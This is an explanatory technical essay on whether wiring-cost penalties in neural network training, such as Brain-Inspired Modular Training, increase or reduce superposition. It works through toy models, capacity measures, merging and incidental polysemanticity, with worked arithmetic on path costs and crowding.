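# Do wiring-cost penalties increase superposition by shrinking the set of active neurons?

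## Wiring costs, active neurons and superposition

Training a neural network adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's errors. A wiring-cost penalty adds an amount to the loss for each connection, in proportion to the connection's strength and length. Training with this penalty shrinks most connections to almost nothing, and a diagram of the trained network often shows only a few neurons joined by a few lines.

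The question is whether those few neurons then each represent more features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents or computes with, such as a vertical edge in an image. Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions or neurons, while keeping them mostly distinguishable. Researchers have proposed wiring costs to make networks easier to understand, but if the penalty removes neurons faster than features, the wiring diagram could look simple even though the remaining neurons each represent several features. Someone who assigned one meaning to each neuron would then misunderstand what the network computes.

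Wiring-cost penalties may increase superposition by removing neurons. In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) divided a fixed number of nonzero weights among more neurons and found that features interfered with each other less. Removing neurons could have the opposite effect. However, no published work appears to have measured superposition under a wiring cost, so for now any answer has to be inferred from related results.

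### The penalty

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, built the penalty into a method that they named Brain-Inspired Modular Training. They begin by giving every neuron a position. In the simplest version the network lies on a plane, each layer forms a row with its neurons spaced evenly across a width A, and the rows sit a fixed height apart. Every connection then has a length d, the distance between the two neurons it joins, as well as a weight w. The loss becomes

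loss = prediction loss + λ Σ d|w|

where the sum runs over all connections and λ sets how heavily wiring counts against accuracy. (Liu and colleagues also charge for biases, the constants that neurons add to their inputs, at a flat rate.)

The width A controls locality, the tendency of strong connections to join neurons that lie close together. Liu and colleagues measure length as the sideways distance plus the height between rows. In their formula-fitting experiments, A is 2 and the height is 0.1, so a connection straight down to the next row has length 0.1 and one from edge to edge has length of about 2.1. The penalty per unit of weight is therefore about 21 times larger for the long connection. At A = 0, all the neurons in a layer share one position, so every connection has the same length and the formula reduces to the standard L1 penalty on the sum of absolute weights. This penalty favors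 sparse weights regardless of which neurons they connect.

A difference between the A = 0 and A = 2 networks can't be attributed to locality alone, because widening the rows also increases the average penalty on a connection. With the numbers above, it rises by a factor of nearly eight if the neurons fill both rows evenly. At the same λ, the penalty therefore pushes the wider network much more strongly towards sparsity, as well as towards short connections.

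The penalty on a weight grows with its magnitude at a constant rate, λd, however small the weight is. A weight therefore stays nonzero only if removing the last small part of it would raise the prediction loss at a rate of at least λd, a threshold that is higher for longer connections. The formula has no term for the number of neurons. A neuron drops out as a side effect, when all its outgoing weights reach zero, or when all its incoming weights do and it can only pass on a constant.

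Liu and colleagues also periodically swap two neurons in a layer during training, along with all their connections, if the swap shortens the wiring. Swapping leaves the network's function unchanged, so it cannot by itself add features to a neuron or remove them. It can only change how heavily connections are penalized from then on.

The idea goes back to neuroscience, where a long nerve fibre uses energy, space and time. Researchers had added connection costs to tiny networks produced by evolutionary algorithms before anyone thought of using such costs for interpretability. In *Biologically-Inspired Spatial Neural Networks*, Wołczyk, Śmieja and colleagues (2019) had already trained networks by gradient descent with a penalty on distance times weight. They let training move the neurons and added a second penalty to keep them from crowding together.

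### Superposition in a small network

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave the standard demonstration of superposition in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Their network compresses five numbers, each representing one feature, into two and is trained to reconstruct the original five. The hidden layer is h = Wx and the output is ReLU(Wᵀh + b), where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each column of W is one feature's direction in the two-dimensional hidden layer. The features differ in importance, meaning that errors on some count more in the loss.

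What the network learns depends on how often the features occur. When all five are usually present, the hidden layer represents the two most important features at right angles, with a dimension each, and leaves out the other three. At 80% sparsity, where each feature is zero four times out of five, it represents four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and leaves out the fifth. At 90% sparsity, it represents all five as the corners of a pentagon.

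Storing extra features causes interference, the error in one feature's readout that comes from another feature's presence. In the opposed pair, one feature points up an axis and the other points down it. If only the first is present, the readout for the second is negative and the ReLU correctly sets it to zero, so errors occur only when both are present and cancel. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works this case out exactly for two features that are each either present (with probability p) or absent. Storing one feature perfectly and leaving out the other gives an expected error of p, while storing both in opposition gives 2p². For p = 0.2, these errors are 0.2 and 0.08, and storing both gives the lower error whenever p is below one half.

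The pentagon is a little worse because neighbouring corners are 72° apart, so a feature active on its own leaks about 31% of its strength into each neighbour's readout. The leak is positive, so the ReLU does not remove it. A negative bias can reduce the leak, but it also weakens the readout of features that are present. This is worthwhile only when the features are rare.

Applying this toy model to wiring costs requires care because Elhage and colleagues wrote its features into the data, which makes them easy to count. Counting features in a trained image or language model is contentious, because nobody has a complete list of them, and Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of "feature" without being fully satisfied by any.

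The two hidden dimensions are also not really neurons. The hidden layer has no activation function, so its axes have no special status and the pentagon can rotate without changing the output. Elhage and colleagues therefore trained another version, with ten features and five neurons, and put a ReLU on the hidden layer, which does single out the axes. For each setting they show, they trained a thousand networks and kept the best, so these solutions are unusually good. When features are present at least half the time, every neuron serves one feature. When features are present 4% of the time or less, each feature corresponds to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Representing one feature by a pattern over several neurons is called spreading. It uses more connections than a dedicated neuron would, which matters once connections are penalized.

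### Polysemantic neurons and merging

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but finding them in a network does not show that the network uses superposition.

If two features each have their own neuron, rotating both feature directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features. The directions are still at right angles, so the features do not interfere, and reversing the rotation recovers the original arrangement. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this kind of rotation as a separate cause of polysemantic neurons. Shi and colleagues use the same example to argue that any definition of superposition should refer to feature directions, not neurons.

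The example matters for wiring costs because the rotated arrangement has a larger total absolute weight. With directions of length 1, the absolute weights add up to 2 in the unrotated arrangement and 2.83 in the rotated one, which has four weights of about 0.71. Even a plain L1 penalty is therefore about 41% larger for the rotated arrangement and should push features back onto single neurons. An experimenter would then see fewer polysemantic neurons, even though neither arrangement has any superposition.

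Polysemantic neurons also occur in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on such networks, where random starting weights can lead several features to share a neuron and a sparsity-inducing penalty or noise can then keep them there. *Spectral Superposition* (2026), describing the same work, adds that training reinforces the overlap once it has formed. A wiring cost is also a sparsity-inducing penalty, so some of the sharing in a network trained with one could arise from this accident of initialization rather than from a shortage of neurons. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) also reports polysemantic neurons in networks with fewer features than neurons. For large language models, the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats superposition as a hypothesis, partly because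 polysemantic neurons alone do not establish it.

Merging is another source of confusion, and probably a more serious one here. In merging, one neuron serves several features that later layers don't need to tell apart. If an output depends only on the sum of two inputs, a single neuron that carries the sum is enough. The neuron responds to both inputs, and a value of 1 doesn't show which one was present, but the output doesn't depend on that. Something similar happens in one of the networks that Liu and colleagues trained to compute the distance between two points, where four coordinates lead to a single active neuron that tracks the squared distance.

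Shi and colleagues use a definition of superposition from Prieto and colleagues that excludes this case. Under that definition, features are in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can recover every feature to within a chosen tolerance. Two merged inputs meet the first condition but not the second.

In an intermediate case, Elhage and colleagues gave their network pairs of features that always occur together. When the network had too little room for all its features, the two in a pair could collapse into one direction that carried roughly their sum. Because the task rewarded telling the two features apart, this collapse lost useful information, so it is better described as giving up half of the pair than as merging, though it looks similar.

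### Two meanings of "active"

Liu and colleagues call a neuron "active" if it still does something useful after training. Elsewhere, the word often describes a neuron that fires (gives a nonzero output) on a particular input. If 100 neurons in a layer survive training but only five fire on any given image, the layer has 100 active neurons in the first sense and five in the second. Below, an active neuron is one that still contributes to the network's output on some inputs after training.

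The distinction matters because the two senses suggest opposite predictions. Elhage and colleagues considered a network penalized only for the neurons that fire. Ten dedicated neurons could then replace one neuron shared by ten rare features at no extra penalty, since usually at most one of the ten would be firing, and there would be less reason for superposition. They predicted less superposition in mixture-of-experts models, which run only some of their parts on each input; Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test of that prediction and did not find one. A wiring cost, by contrast, penalizes a connection all the time, whether or not the neuron at the end of it ever fires, so using ten dedicated neurons for ten rare features means a penalty for ten sets of connections.

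Even in the chosen sense, counting active neurons requires a threshold below which a connection is ignored. Liu and colleagues draw every weight in their diagrams, with line thickness proportional to strength, and note that the diagrams look sparse because very thin lines are invisible. A neuron that seems to be gone may therefore still have weak connections. A safer method is to set small weights to zero and measure the error before counting. Liu and colleagues ran this kind of pruning test on one toy problem, to compare how well different penalties prepare a network for pruning. Any report of the count should include the threshold, since a stricter one leaves fewer neurons.

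### Two measures

The simpler measure is features per active neuron, the number of features a layer represents divided by the number of its active neurons. A penalty can change both numbers. For example, a penalty might reduce the active neurons from 20 to ten in a layer that represents 40 features. If all 40 features survive, the ratio rises from 2 to 4 and superposition has increased. If only ten survive, the ratio falls to 1 and each feature could have a neuron to itself. If 20 survive, the ratio stays at 2 even though the layer now represents half as many features. The ratio is therefore hard to interpret without the feature count.

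Elhage and colleagues estimate the number of features by adding up the squared lengths of the columns of W, because a fully represented feature has a column of length close to 1 and an absent one has a column of length close to 0. This estimate could be too low under a wiring cost, because the penalty also shrinks the weights it doesn't remove. A feature whose column has shrunk to length 0.7 would count as about half a feature, even if later layers scale it back up and recover it fully.

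The second measure avoids part of that problem. Scherlis and colleagues define the capacity of feature i, roughly the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself, as

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

where Wᵢ is the vector of weights from feature i into the layer, the dot stands for the ordinary dot product, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature at right angles to all the others has a capacity of 1, one that is absent has a capacity of 0 by convention, and the capacities in a layer can never add up to more than its number of dimensions. Shrinking all the weights by the same factor changes nothing. Elhage and colleagues use the same quantity under the name of feature dimensionality.

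All directions in the pentagon have length 1, so the numerator for a feature at any corner is 1. The denominator is the sum of 1 for the feature itself, 0.095 for each of the two neighbours at 72° and 0.655 for each of the two features at 144°, which is 2.5. The capacity is therefore 1/2.5, or 0.4. The table applies both measures to the three arrangements in the five-feature network, treating dimensions as neurons.

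| Sparsity of the features | Features represented | Features per dimension | Capacity of each represented feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 5 | 2.5 | 0.4 |

The capacities add up to 2 in every row, so we can't use total capacity to assess superposition in this network and need to look at how the total is divided among the features.

Rotating a set of directions doesn't change their dot products, so polysemanticity that comes from rotation alone doesn't affect capacity, as should be the case for a measure of superposition. Capacity is much worse at distinguishing superposition from merging. If two features share one neuron with weights of 1 and −1, each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, and they are in superposition if they are rare enough. If the weights are both 1, the features are merged, because the neuron carries only their sum, but each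 still has a capacity of 0.5 because the formula squares the dot products, which removes their sign.

To tell superposition from merging, an experimenter has to train a decoder and check whether it can recover both features. Shi and colleagues show that for the opposed pair, the best linear decoder explains only half of the variance in each feature, however rare the features are, while a decoder with a ReLU approaches perfect recovery as they get rarer. An experimenter who used only a linear decoder could therefore mistake superposition for merging, and would then undercount the features in the layers where they are most crowded.

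## The case that wiring costs increase superposition

The argument that a wiring cost increases superposition has four steps:

1. The penalty removes connections.
2. Neurons left without useful connections drop out.
3. The task still needs as many features as before.
4. Each remaining neuron therefore carries more features.

No published work appears to make the whole argument, so this version combines two separate lines of research. Liu and colleagues provide the evidence that connections and neurons disappear, but they mention superposition only once, as something that complicates interpretability. The last step comes from research on superposition, which usually assumes a fixed number of neurons and doesn't examine how a wiring penalty would change that number. Neither line of research shows that the features survive the penalty.

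Suppose a layer represents 200 features. Reducing its active neurons from 400 to 100 raises the number of features per active neuron from 0.5 to 2. Superposition doesn't have to increase as long as at least 200 neurons remain, because each feature can have its own. Below 200, some features have to overlap, because a layer can't hold more directions at right angles to one another than it has neurons. *Spectral Superposition* starts from this fact, and Scherlis and colleagues list the shortage of neurons as one of several causes of polysemantic neurons. With 100 neurons, the average capacity of the 200 features is at most 0.5.

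How soon a penalty would force features to share neurons depends on how many spare neurons the network has to begin with. A small network that fits a simple formula may have many more neurons than it needs, and could lose most of them before any features had to share. Elhage and colleagues suspect that large models are in the opposite position, because the number of features that might be useful to them is enormous. If so, a large model would have no spare neurons to lose.

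### Losing neurons but keeping features

Networks trained with a wiring cost lose neurons. In one of Liu and colleagues' experiments, a network learned to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. It started densely connected, ended with six useful hidden neurons, and still had 100% accuracy.

Fewer connections don't always mean fewer neurons, though. *Coupled Hebbian learning and evolutionary dynamics in a formal model* (2015) simulated evolving networks in which every synapse, a connection between two neurons, reduced fitness. As the cost per synapse rose, each neuron formed fewer synapses and performance declined somewhat, but the number of connected neurons stayed about the same. The cost didn't depend on a connection's length or strength, so it is only loosely comparable to a wiring-cost penalty. Still, the result suggests that a network can lose many of its connections before it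 loses a neuron that the task requires.

The assumption that the network keeps all its features has weaker support. Elhage and colleagues studied toy networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden dimensions, and reported that doubling the number of dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns. By the same rule, halving the dimensions would halve the number of features and leave the ratio of features to dimensions unchanged. If a wiring cost only narrowed the layer, networks like these would drop features instead of packing them more tightly.

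### Why the penalty concentrates computation

The penalty doesn't count neurons, so it isn't obvious why some should drop out altogether when all the connections could become weaker instead. In a single layer of weights, two weights of 0.5 incur the same penalty as one weight of 1 over the same distance. But a signal that passes through a hidden neuron crosses two connections, and their weights multiply.

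A path from an input through one ReLU neuron to an output has two connections. The incoming connection has weight w₁ and length d₁, and the outgoing one has weight w₂ and length d₂. A ReLU passes positive values on unchanged, so if both weights are positive, the path multiplies a positive input by c = w₁w₂, the gain of the path. Doubling w₁ and halving w₂ has no effect on the output, but it changes the wiring cost, d₁w₁ + d₂w₂.

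The product of those two terms is d₁d₂c, which is fixed once the gain and the lengths are. Two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal, so each term should be √(d₁d₂c), and

minimum cost of a path = 2√(d₁d₂c)

Training should drift towards this balance, because the way the two weights divide the gain changes the penalty but not the prediction loss.

Rescaling also reduces the effect of distance. In Liu and colleagues' formula-fitting networks, the shortest connections have length 0.1 and the longest 2.1. A path with one connection of each length, both with weight 1, costs 2.2. If the weight on the short connection rises to about 4.6 and the weight on the long one falls to about 0.22, the gain is still 1 but the cost falls to 0.92.

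The important part of the formula is the square root, which makes the cost concave in c: each additional unit of gain costs less than the one before. With unit lengths, a path with a gain of 1 costs 2. Doubling its gain adds only 0.83, whereas a second neuron with a gain of 1 adds another 2. If two neurons each do half of the same job, their total cost is

2 × 2√(d₁d₂c/2) = √2 × 2√(d₁d₂c)

or about 41% more than the cost of one neuron doing all of it. Ten neurons dividing the job equally would cost √10, or about 3.2, times as much. The penalty therefore favors moving the whole job to one neuron and letting the others go.

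Weight decay, the most common penalty on weights, does not have this effect. It penalizes squared weights, and the minimum of w₁² + w₂² for a given gain c = w₁w₂ is 2c. Because this minimum is proportional to c, two neurons that each provide half the gain incur the same total penalty as one neuron that provides all of it.

The derivation is exact for ReLU but not for every activation function. In their formula-fitting experiments, Liu and colleagues used SiLU, a smooth curve that resembles ReLU for large inputs. One of their networks used the bend in that curve to approximate x². Changing an incoming weight in that network would change the shape of the result as well as its scale, and no outgoing weight could fully compensate, so the square root is only a rough guide to the SiLU networks.

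The two neurons in this comparison do the same job. A penalty that removes duplicates could shrink the example layer from 400 neurons to 200 without making any two features share a neuron. To shrink the layer below 200, the penalty has to favor using one neuron for different features.

### Sharing a neuron between two inputs

Suppose a network has to compute ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) from two inputs, and every connection has length 1. If each input has its own neuron, the network needs two paths, each with a gain of 1. Each path has a wiring cost of at least 2, so the minimum total is 4.

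The alternative is a single neuron that adds the inputs before applying the ReLU. If both incoming weights are w, the outgoing weight has to be 1/w to give each input a gain of 1. The wiring cost is then 2w + 1/w, which has a minimum of 2√2, or about 2.83, when w is about 0.71. This is 29% less than the wiring cost of the dedicated neurons, because both inputs share one outgoing connection.

The shared neuron gives the wrong answer only when both inputs are nonzero and have opposite signs. For example, if x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −0.4, the correct output is 1 but the network gives 0.6. The size of the error is always the smaller of the two inputs' absolute values. If each input is nonzero with probability p, independently of the other and with either sign equally likely, errors occur with probability p²/2. For inputs that are nonzero 10% of the time, that is one in 200 examples.

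If inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1 when present, the mean squared error from sharing is p²/12. With the gains held at 1, sharing lowers the total loss when this error is smaller than 1.17λ, the reduction in the wiring penalty. That requires λ to be above about 0.0007 for inputs present 10% of the time, and above about 0.07 for inputs that are always present. Liu and colleagues used values of λ between 0.001 and 0.01 in their formula-fitting experiments, where the inputs were practically never zero. Their wire lengths and tasks were different, but a penalty of that strength looks much more likely to make sparse inputs share a neuron than dense ones.

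Larger groups of inputs sharing a neuron save more wiring but also cause more errors. If a neuron's incoming connections have a total wiring cost of I and its outgoing connections have a total of O, rescaling can reduce the sum to 2√(I·O). For the sum of ten rectified inputs, the wiring cost is therefore 20 with ten dedicated neurons and about 6.3 with one shared neuron. But ten inputs form 45 pairs that can have opposite signs and cause errors, while two inputs form only one. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the group's size, so at some point the errors from adding another input outweigh the wiring saved.

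Unlike a plain L1 penalty, a wiring cost also depends on distance. Suppose that the shared neuron is close to x₁ and that its connection to x₂ has length L, while other connections still have length 1. The shared neuron's minimum wiring cost is then 2√(1 + L), which exceeds the minimum of 4 for two dedicated neurons when L is greater than 3. Locality should therefore limit sharing between distant inputs, although a network that can also swap its input neurons, as most of Liu and colleagues' networks could, may bring the two inputs closer together.

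The example shows that a wiring cost can favor using fewer neurons and making one of them polysemantic. But the example counts as merging rather than superposition, because the shared neuron has the same value, 0.71, whether only x₁ or only x₂ is 1, and so it fails the recovery test that Shi and colleagues use.

The features-per-neuron ratio can fail to distinguish merging from superposition. Counting x₁ and x₂ as features makes the ratio rise from 1 to 2 when one shared neuron replaces the two dedicated ones. If the network now represents their sum as a single feature, the ratio is still 1. Merging therefore undermines the premise that the task needs as many features as before. A network that needed both values later would require more connections to separate them, which could cancel the saving in wiring.

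### Incidental polysemanticity

Features can also come to share a neuron because of random initialization, even when sharing has no benefit. *Incidental polysemanticity* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2023) showed this in a toy network similar to the one Elhage and colleagues used, but with at least as many hidden neurons as features.

Their penalty was on the neurons' activations rather than the weights, which would normally make the result hard to apply to a wiring cost. But each input in their training data contained exactly one feature, with a value of 1, so the activations it produced were that feature's weights. Penalizing the absolute activations was therefore the same as penalizing the absolute weights, and for this network the result also holds for an L1 penalty on the weights. With more varied data, where some features are rarer than others, the two penalties would differ.

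Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Leaving aside interference and a constant factor, a weight of size |w| changes during training at the rate

(1 − s)|w| − λ

where s is the sum of the squares of all the feature's weights. The first term is the benefit of representing the feature, and it is larger for larger weights. The second is the penalty, which is the same for all of them. Weights above λ/(1 − s) grow and weights below it shrink. As s approaches 1, that threshold rises and overtakes more and more of the weights, until only one is left. The neuron that happened to have the largest weight at the start usually ends up with the feature.

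Two features can have their largest weight on the same neuron by chance. With m neurons, the probability is 1/m for any pair. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and one or both of the weights soon fall to zero. If they have opposite signs, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features stay. With n features there are about n²/2 pairs, and half of the coincidences involve opposite signs, which gives about n²/(4m) shared neurons. Lecomte and colleagues tested this formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and found it fairly accurate. It predicts 64 shared neurons for the narrowest layer and four for the widest.

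For 200 features and 400 neurons, the formula predicts about 25 shared neurons. Neurons that represent no feature lose all their weights. If every feature is represented, only 175 neurons remain active, and the layer has 1.14 features per active neuron, compared with 0.5 if all 400 were active. The two features on a shared neuron can be told apart because one makes its value positive and the other makes it negative. This is superposition relative to the active neurons, although the layer had enough neurons to give each feature its own.

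Unlike scarcity, this route produces sharing by chance. In the toy network, the penalty ensures that each feature settles on a single neuron, and the random starting weights determine which one. Each feature ends up with one weight of about 1 whether or not it shares its neuron, so sharing doesn't change the total penalty. Adding neurons also helps much less than it does with scarcity. Scarcity ends once there are as many neurons as features, but for 200 features it would take about 10,000 neurons to reduce the expected number of accidental pairs to one.

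It is unclear how often this would happen outside the toy network. Its hidden neurons have no activation function and can take negative values. ReLU neurons cannot, so a layer of them would need some other way to tell the two features apart. The toy network's features also never occur together, so an opposed pair never causes an error. In the discussion below *Incidental polysemanticity*, a reader predicted that sharing would become much rarer, and might disappear, if features occurred independently and sometimes coincided. The reply was that the result did depend on features not coinciding, but that most unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. *Spectral Superposition* gives marine biology and abstract algebra as an example of such a pair.

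Elhage and colleagues report a seemingly opposite result, in which an L1 penalty on the hidden activations of their toy networks eliminated superposition but raised the loss. Those networks had more features than dimensions, and Elhage and colleagues interpret the penalty as eliminating features below a certain importance. Lecomte and colleagues used networks with enough dimensions for every feature, and kept the penalty weak enough that it didn't wipe out all the weights at the start. The two results are compatible, and suggest that the effect of a sparsity penalty depends on its strength and on how many features the layer has to represent relative to its dimensions.

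Lecomte and colleagues also propose a way to repair an accidentally shared neuron. An experimenter would duplicate the neuron, halve the outgoing weights of both copies, add a little noise to their incoming weights and continue training, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. A wiring-cost penalty would work against this. If the original neuron's incoming and outgoing connections contribute equally to the penalty, duplicating the neuron raises its penalty by 50% at first, because the incoming connections now exist twice. Even after rescaling, the penalty is 41% higher than the original for as long as the copies do the same job. The penalty could therefore eliminate one copy before the two diverge, so an experimenter would probably have to switch the penalty off for the first few steps.

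## The case that wiring costs reduce superposition

A wiring-cost penalty discourages connections, and superposition usually needs more of them even though it uses fewer neurons. Features that share neurons generally have to spread over several neurons each to remain distinguishable, and each extra neuron adds an incoming and an outgoing connection. If free neurons are available nearby, giving each feature its own neuron uses less wire. The penalty would then remove only unneeded neurons and leave about one feature per active neuron.

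The case for this prediction rests on arithmetic, and on trained networks in which researchers measured superposition or wiring costs but not both.

### The cost of spreading a feature

When two features each have a single positive connection to the same ReLU neuron, the neuron merges them. Making one of the weights negative doesn't help, because without a bias the ReLU sets that feature's signal to zero. But if each feature activates a different set of neurons, the pattern of active neurons identifies the feature.

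Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, found patterns of this kind in a trained network. The network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs, with about two inputs nonzero at a time. Each feature ended up strongly connected to 5–7 neurons, and each neuron served 10–12 features. The output layer read each feature from essentially the same neurons that encoded it. As a check, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the hidden values produced by one feature onto the neurons of another, and the network's strongest output was always the second feature.

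Dividing a feature equally among s neurons multiplies its minimum wiring cost by √s, for the same reason that duplicate neurons cost more than one. For a gain of 1 and connections of length 1, the cost rises from 2 to 2√s. The network above averages 5.5 neurons per feature, which makes the factor about 2.3. Its 100 features would need a wiring cost of about 470, compared with 200 for 100 dedicated neurons, not counting the small negative weights between each feature and the other neurons. The network was trained without a wiring cost, so nothing discouraged it from using many connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, likewise expect a network with few connections per neuron to spread its concepts less.

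Squared penalties such as weight decay don't discourage spreading a feature across several neurons. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues point out in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* (2022) that replacing a neuron with four weaker copies leaves such penalties unchanged but would double a wiring cost.

A wiring-cost penalty might reduce the number of neurons per feature instead of eliminating superposition. The penalty is only 41% higher with two neurons per feature than with one, and 50 neurons form 1,225 pairs, which is plenty for 100 features. But an overlap causes more interference when each feature uses fewer neurons. If a readout averages over a feature's neurons, activating another feature that shares one of them produces a fifth of the full readout when each feature has five neurons, and half when each has two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested codes they designed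 and got the lowest loss with five neurons per feature, although their loss used the fourth power of the error, which weights large errors especially heavily.

### Three features in two neurons

The smallest useful example has three features, each present (1) or absent (0), and two ReLU neurons, n₁ and n₂. Feature 1 activates only n₁, feature 2 activates only n₂, and feature 3 activates both, so their codes are (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). Elhage and colleagues found this code in networks with ten features and five neurons when features were present about 20% to 50% of the time. The three most important features each had their own neuron, and the next three shared the remaining two.

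For binary features, three simple readouts are enough:

- feature 1: ReLU(n₁ − n₂)
- feature 2: ReLU(n₂ − n₁)
- feature 3: ReLU(n₁ + n₂ − 1)

They recover any feature that occurs alone, but they make mistakes when features coincide.

| Features present | n₁, n₂ | Readouts for features 1, 2, 3 | Correct values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
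| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2 | 0, 1, 2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| All three | 2, 2 | 0, 0, 3 | 1, 1, 1 |

The worst confusion is between features 1 and 2 being active together and feature 3 being active alone. Both cases activate the two neurons equally, so no readout could distinguish them.

This network has ten connections, four into the neurons and six out of them. A network with a dedicated neuron for each of the three features would need only six. Two of the four extra connections come from spreading feature 3 over both neurons. The other two have negative weights and keep feature 3 out of the readouts for features 1 and 2.

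With all weights equal to 1 or −1 and all lengths equal to 1, each neuron has an incoming wiring cost of 2 and an outgoing wiring cost of 3. Rescaling reduces the sum from 5 to 2√6, or about 4.9, so the whole network has a wiring cost of about 9.8, compared with 6 for the dedicated neurons. These figures exclude biases, and counting the bias in the third readout at the same rate would add 1.

Dedicated neurons also make no errors. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the superposed network's expected squared error, summed over the three outputs, is 5p² + p³, or 0.051 when p = 0.1. As long as a third neuron is available at the same distance, the dedicated network therefore has lower wiring cost and lower prediction loss, so no value of λ would favor superposition.

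The penalty also makes the readouts less accurate by shrinking the negative weights that cancel feature 3. As a negative weight approaches the value that would cancel the leak completely, the benefit of strengthening it further falls to zero, but the penalty keeps growing at the same rate. For features present 5% of the time and λ = 0.01, training would leave roughly a tenth of the leak in place, so the errors in the table are a best case.

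No encoding can use less wire than dedicated neurons in this example. Each feature has its own input and its own output, so the paths that carry one feature share no connections with those that carry another. Turning on a feature has to raise its output by 1. A ReLU never enlarges a change in its input, so the gains of the feature's paths, ignoring their signs, must add up to at least 1. Because the wiring cost of a path grows with the square root of its gain, the total is lowest when a single path carries the feature, at a wiring cost of 2. Any network that fully recovers n such features therefore has a wiring cost of at least 2n, the same as n dedicated neurons.

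This limit doesn't apply to merging, which saves wire because several features share an output. It also doesn't apply directly to the middle layers of a deep network, where features may arrive and leave as patterns over many neurons. Such a layer might save some wire by passing the patterns on without separating them.

Opposed pairs are an exception to the rule that features must spread. If a hidden neuron has no activation function, two features can share it with weights of 1 and −1, at a total wiring cost of 4. Two dedicated neurons have the same total cost, so the penalty neither encourages nor discourages the pair.

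A ReLU neuron can also hold an opposed pair of features if a bias keeps its value positive. Elhage and colleagues report that networks with hidden biases shift their neurons into their linear range. But Liu and colleagues' penalty also includes biases. If biases are penalized at the same rate as weights, the neuron's own bias and the two needed to read the features would raise the minimum penalty for the pair to about 6.9. A third feature wouldn't fit, because a readout with a single ReLU can respond only to values above a threshold or only to values below one.

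### Energy costs and single-purpose neurons

Theoretical work on the brain also concludes that keeping activity low favors neurons that each respond to one variable. Whittington and colleagues studied layers in which neurons with nonnegative activity represent several independent variables. A neuron that carries 0.8 of one variable minus 0.6 of another needs a bias large enough to keep its activity from going negative. If the variables range from −1 to 1, that bias is 1.4, while a neuron that carries one variable with the same variance needs a bias of only 1. If the values are evenly spread over that range, the average squared activity is about 2.3 for the mixed neuron and 1.3 for the neuron with one variable. They prove that when total squared activity is minimized for a fixed total variance, every neuron responds to at most one variable.

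The proof concerns activity rather than wiring, and the theorem about recovering the variables requires at least as many neurons as variables. It therefore explains why a network with enough neurons would avoid polysemantic neurons, but it doesn't show that an energy cost would eliminate superposition when neurons are scarce. Whittington and colleagues also report that sparsity constraints didn't separate the variables in their linear networks, and they attribute the separation they did find to requiring nonnegative activity. A plain L1 penalty might not have the same effect in layers where activity can be negative.

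Even with enough neurons, the result has exceptions. In a correction to the paper, Whittington and colleagues restrict the recovery theorem to linear representations, because they found a nonlinear representation with mixed neurons that uses half as much activity energy as the best linear one. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that whether variables get separate neurons depends on which combinations of their values occur, not on whether the variables are independent. They get separate neurons if those combinations are sufficiently spread out. This fits the bias argument, since a mixed neuron needs a smaller bias if its variables never take their worst values together.

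### Crowding

The three-feature comparison assumed that the third neuron was as close as the other two. Suppose instead that both of its connections have length d, because other features already use the neurons in between, while all other connections still have length 1. The third feature's dedicated path then costs 2d, and

cost of three dedicated neurons = 4 + 2d

The superposed network uses only the two nearby neurons and still has a cost of 9.8. It has the lower cost when d is greater than about 2.9, or about 3.4 if the bias in the third readout counts too.

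If only one of the third neuron's connections is long, rescaling can put most of the gain on the short one. The path's penalty is then 2√d, and d has to exceed about 8.4 before superposition has the lower penalty. Wołczyk and colleagues chose a sigmoid activation function instead of ReLU because a ReLU network could use this kind of rescaling to reduce the penalty without changing its spatial structure.

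The wiring that superposition saves also has to outweigh the interference it causes. With d = 5, superposition reduces the wiring cost by 4.2, which lowers the loss by 0.042 if λ is 0.01. This is less than the expected error from interference when features are present 10% of the time (0.051), but more than the expected error when they are present 5% of the time (0.013). Crowding therefore favors superposition mainly for rare features.

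A wiring-cost penalty can increase or reduce superposition, depending on whether nearby neurons are free. If they are all in use, the penalty favors sharing them over using distant ones. If some are free, each feature can have its own neuron with little added penalty. Liu and colleagues' networks should often have free neurons nearby, because their neurons have fixed, evenly spaced positions and most end up unused. Swapping also helps, since it can exchange a useful but distant neuron for an unused one nearby. Adding neurons to a layer without increasing its physical width would put free neurons closer together and should reduce superposition further.

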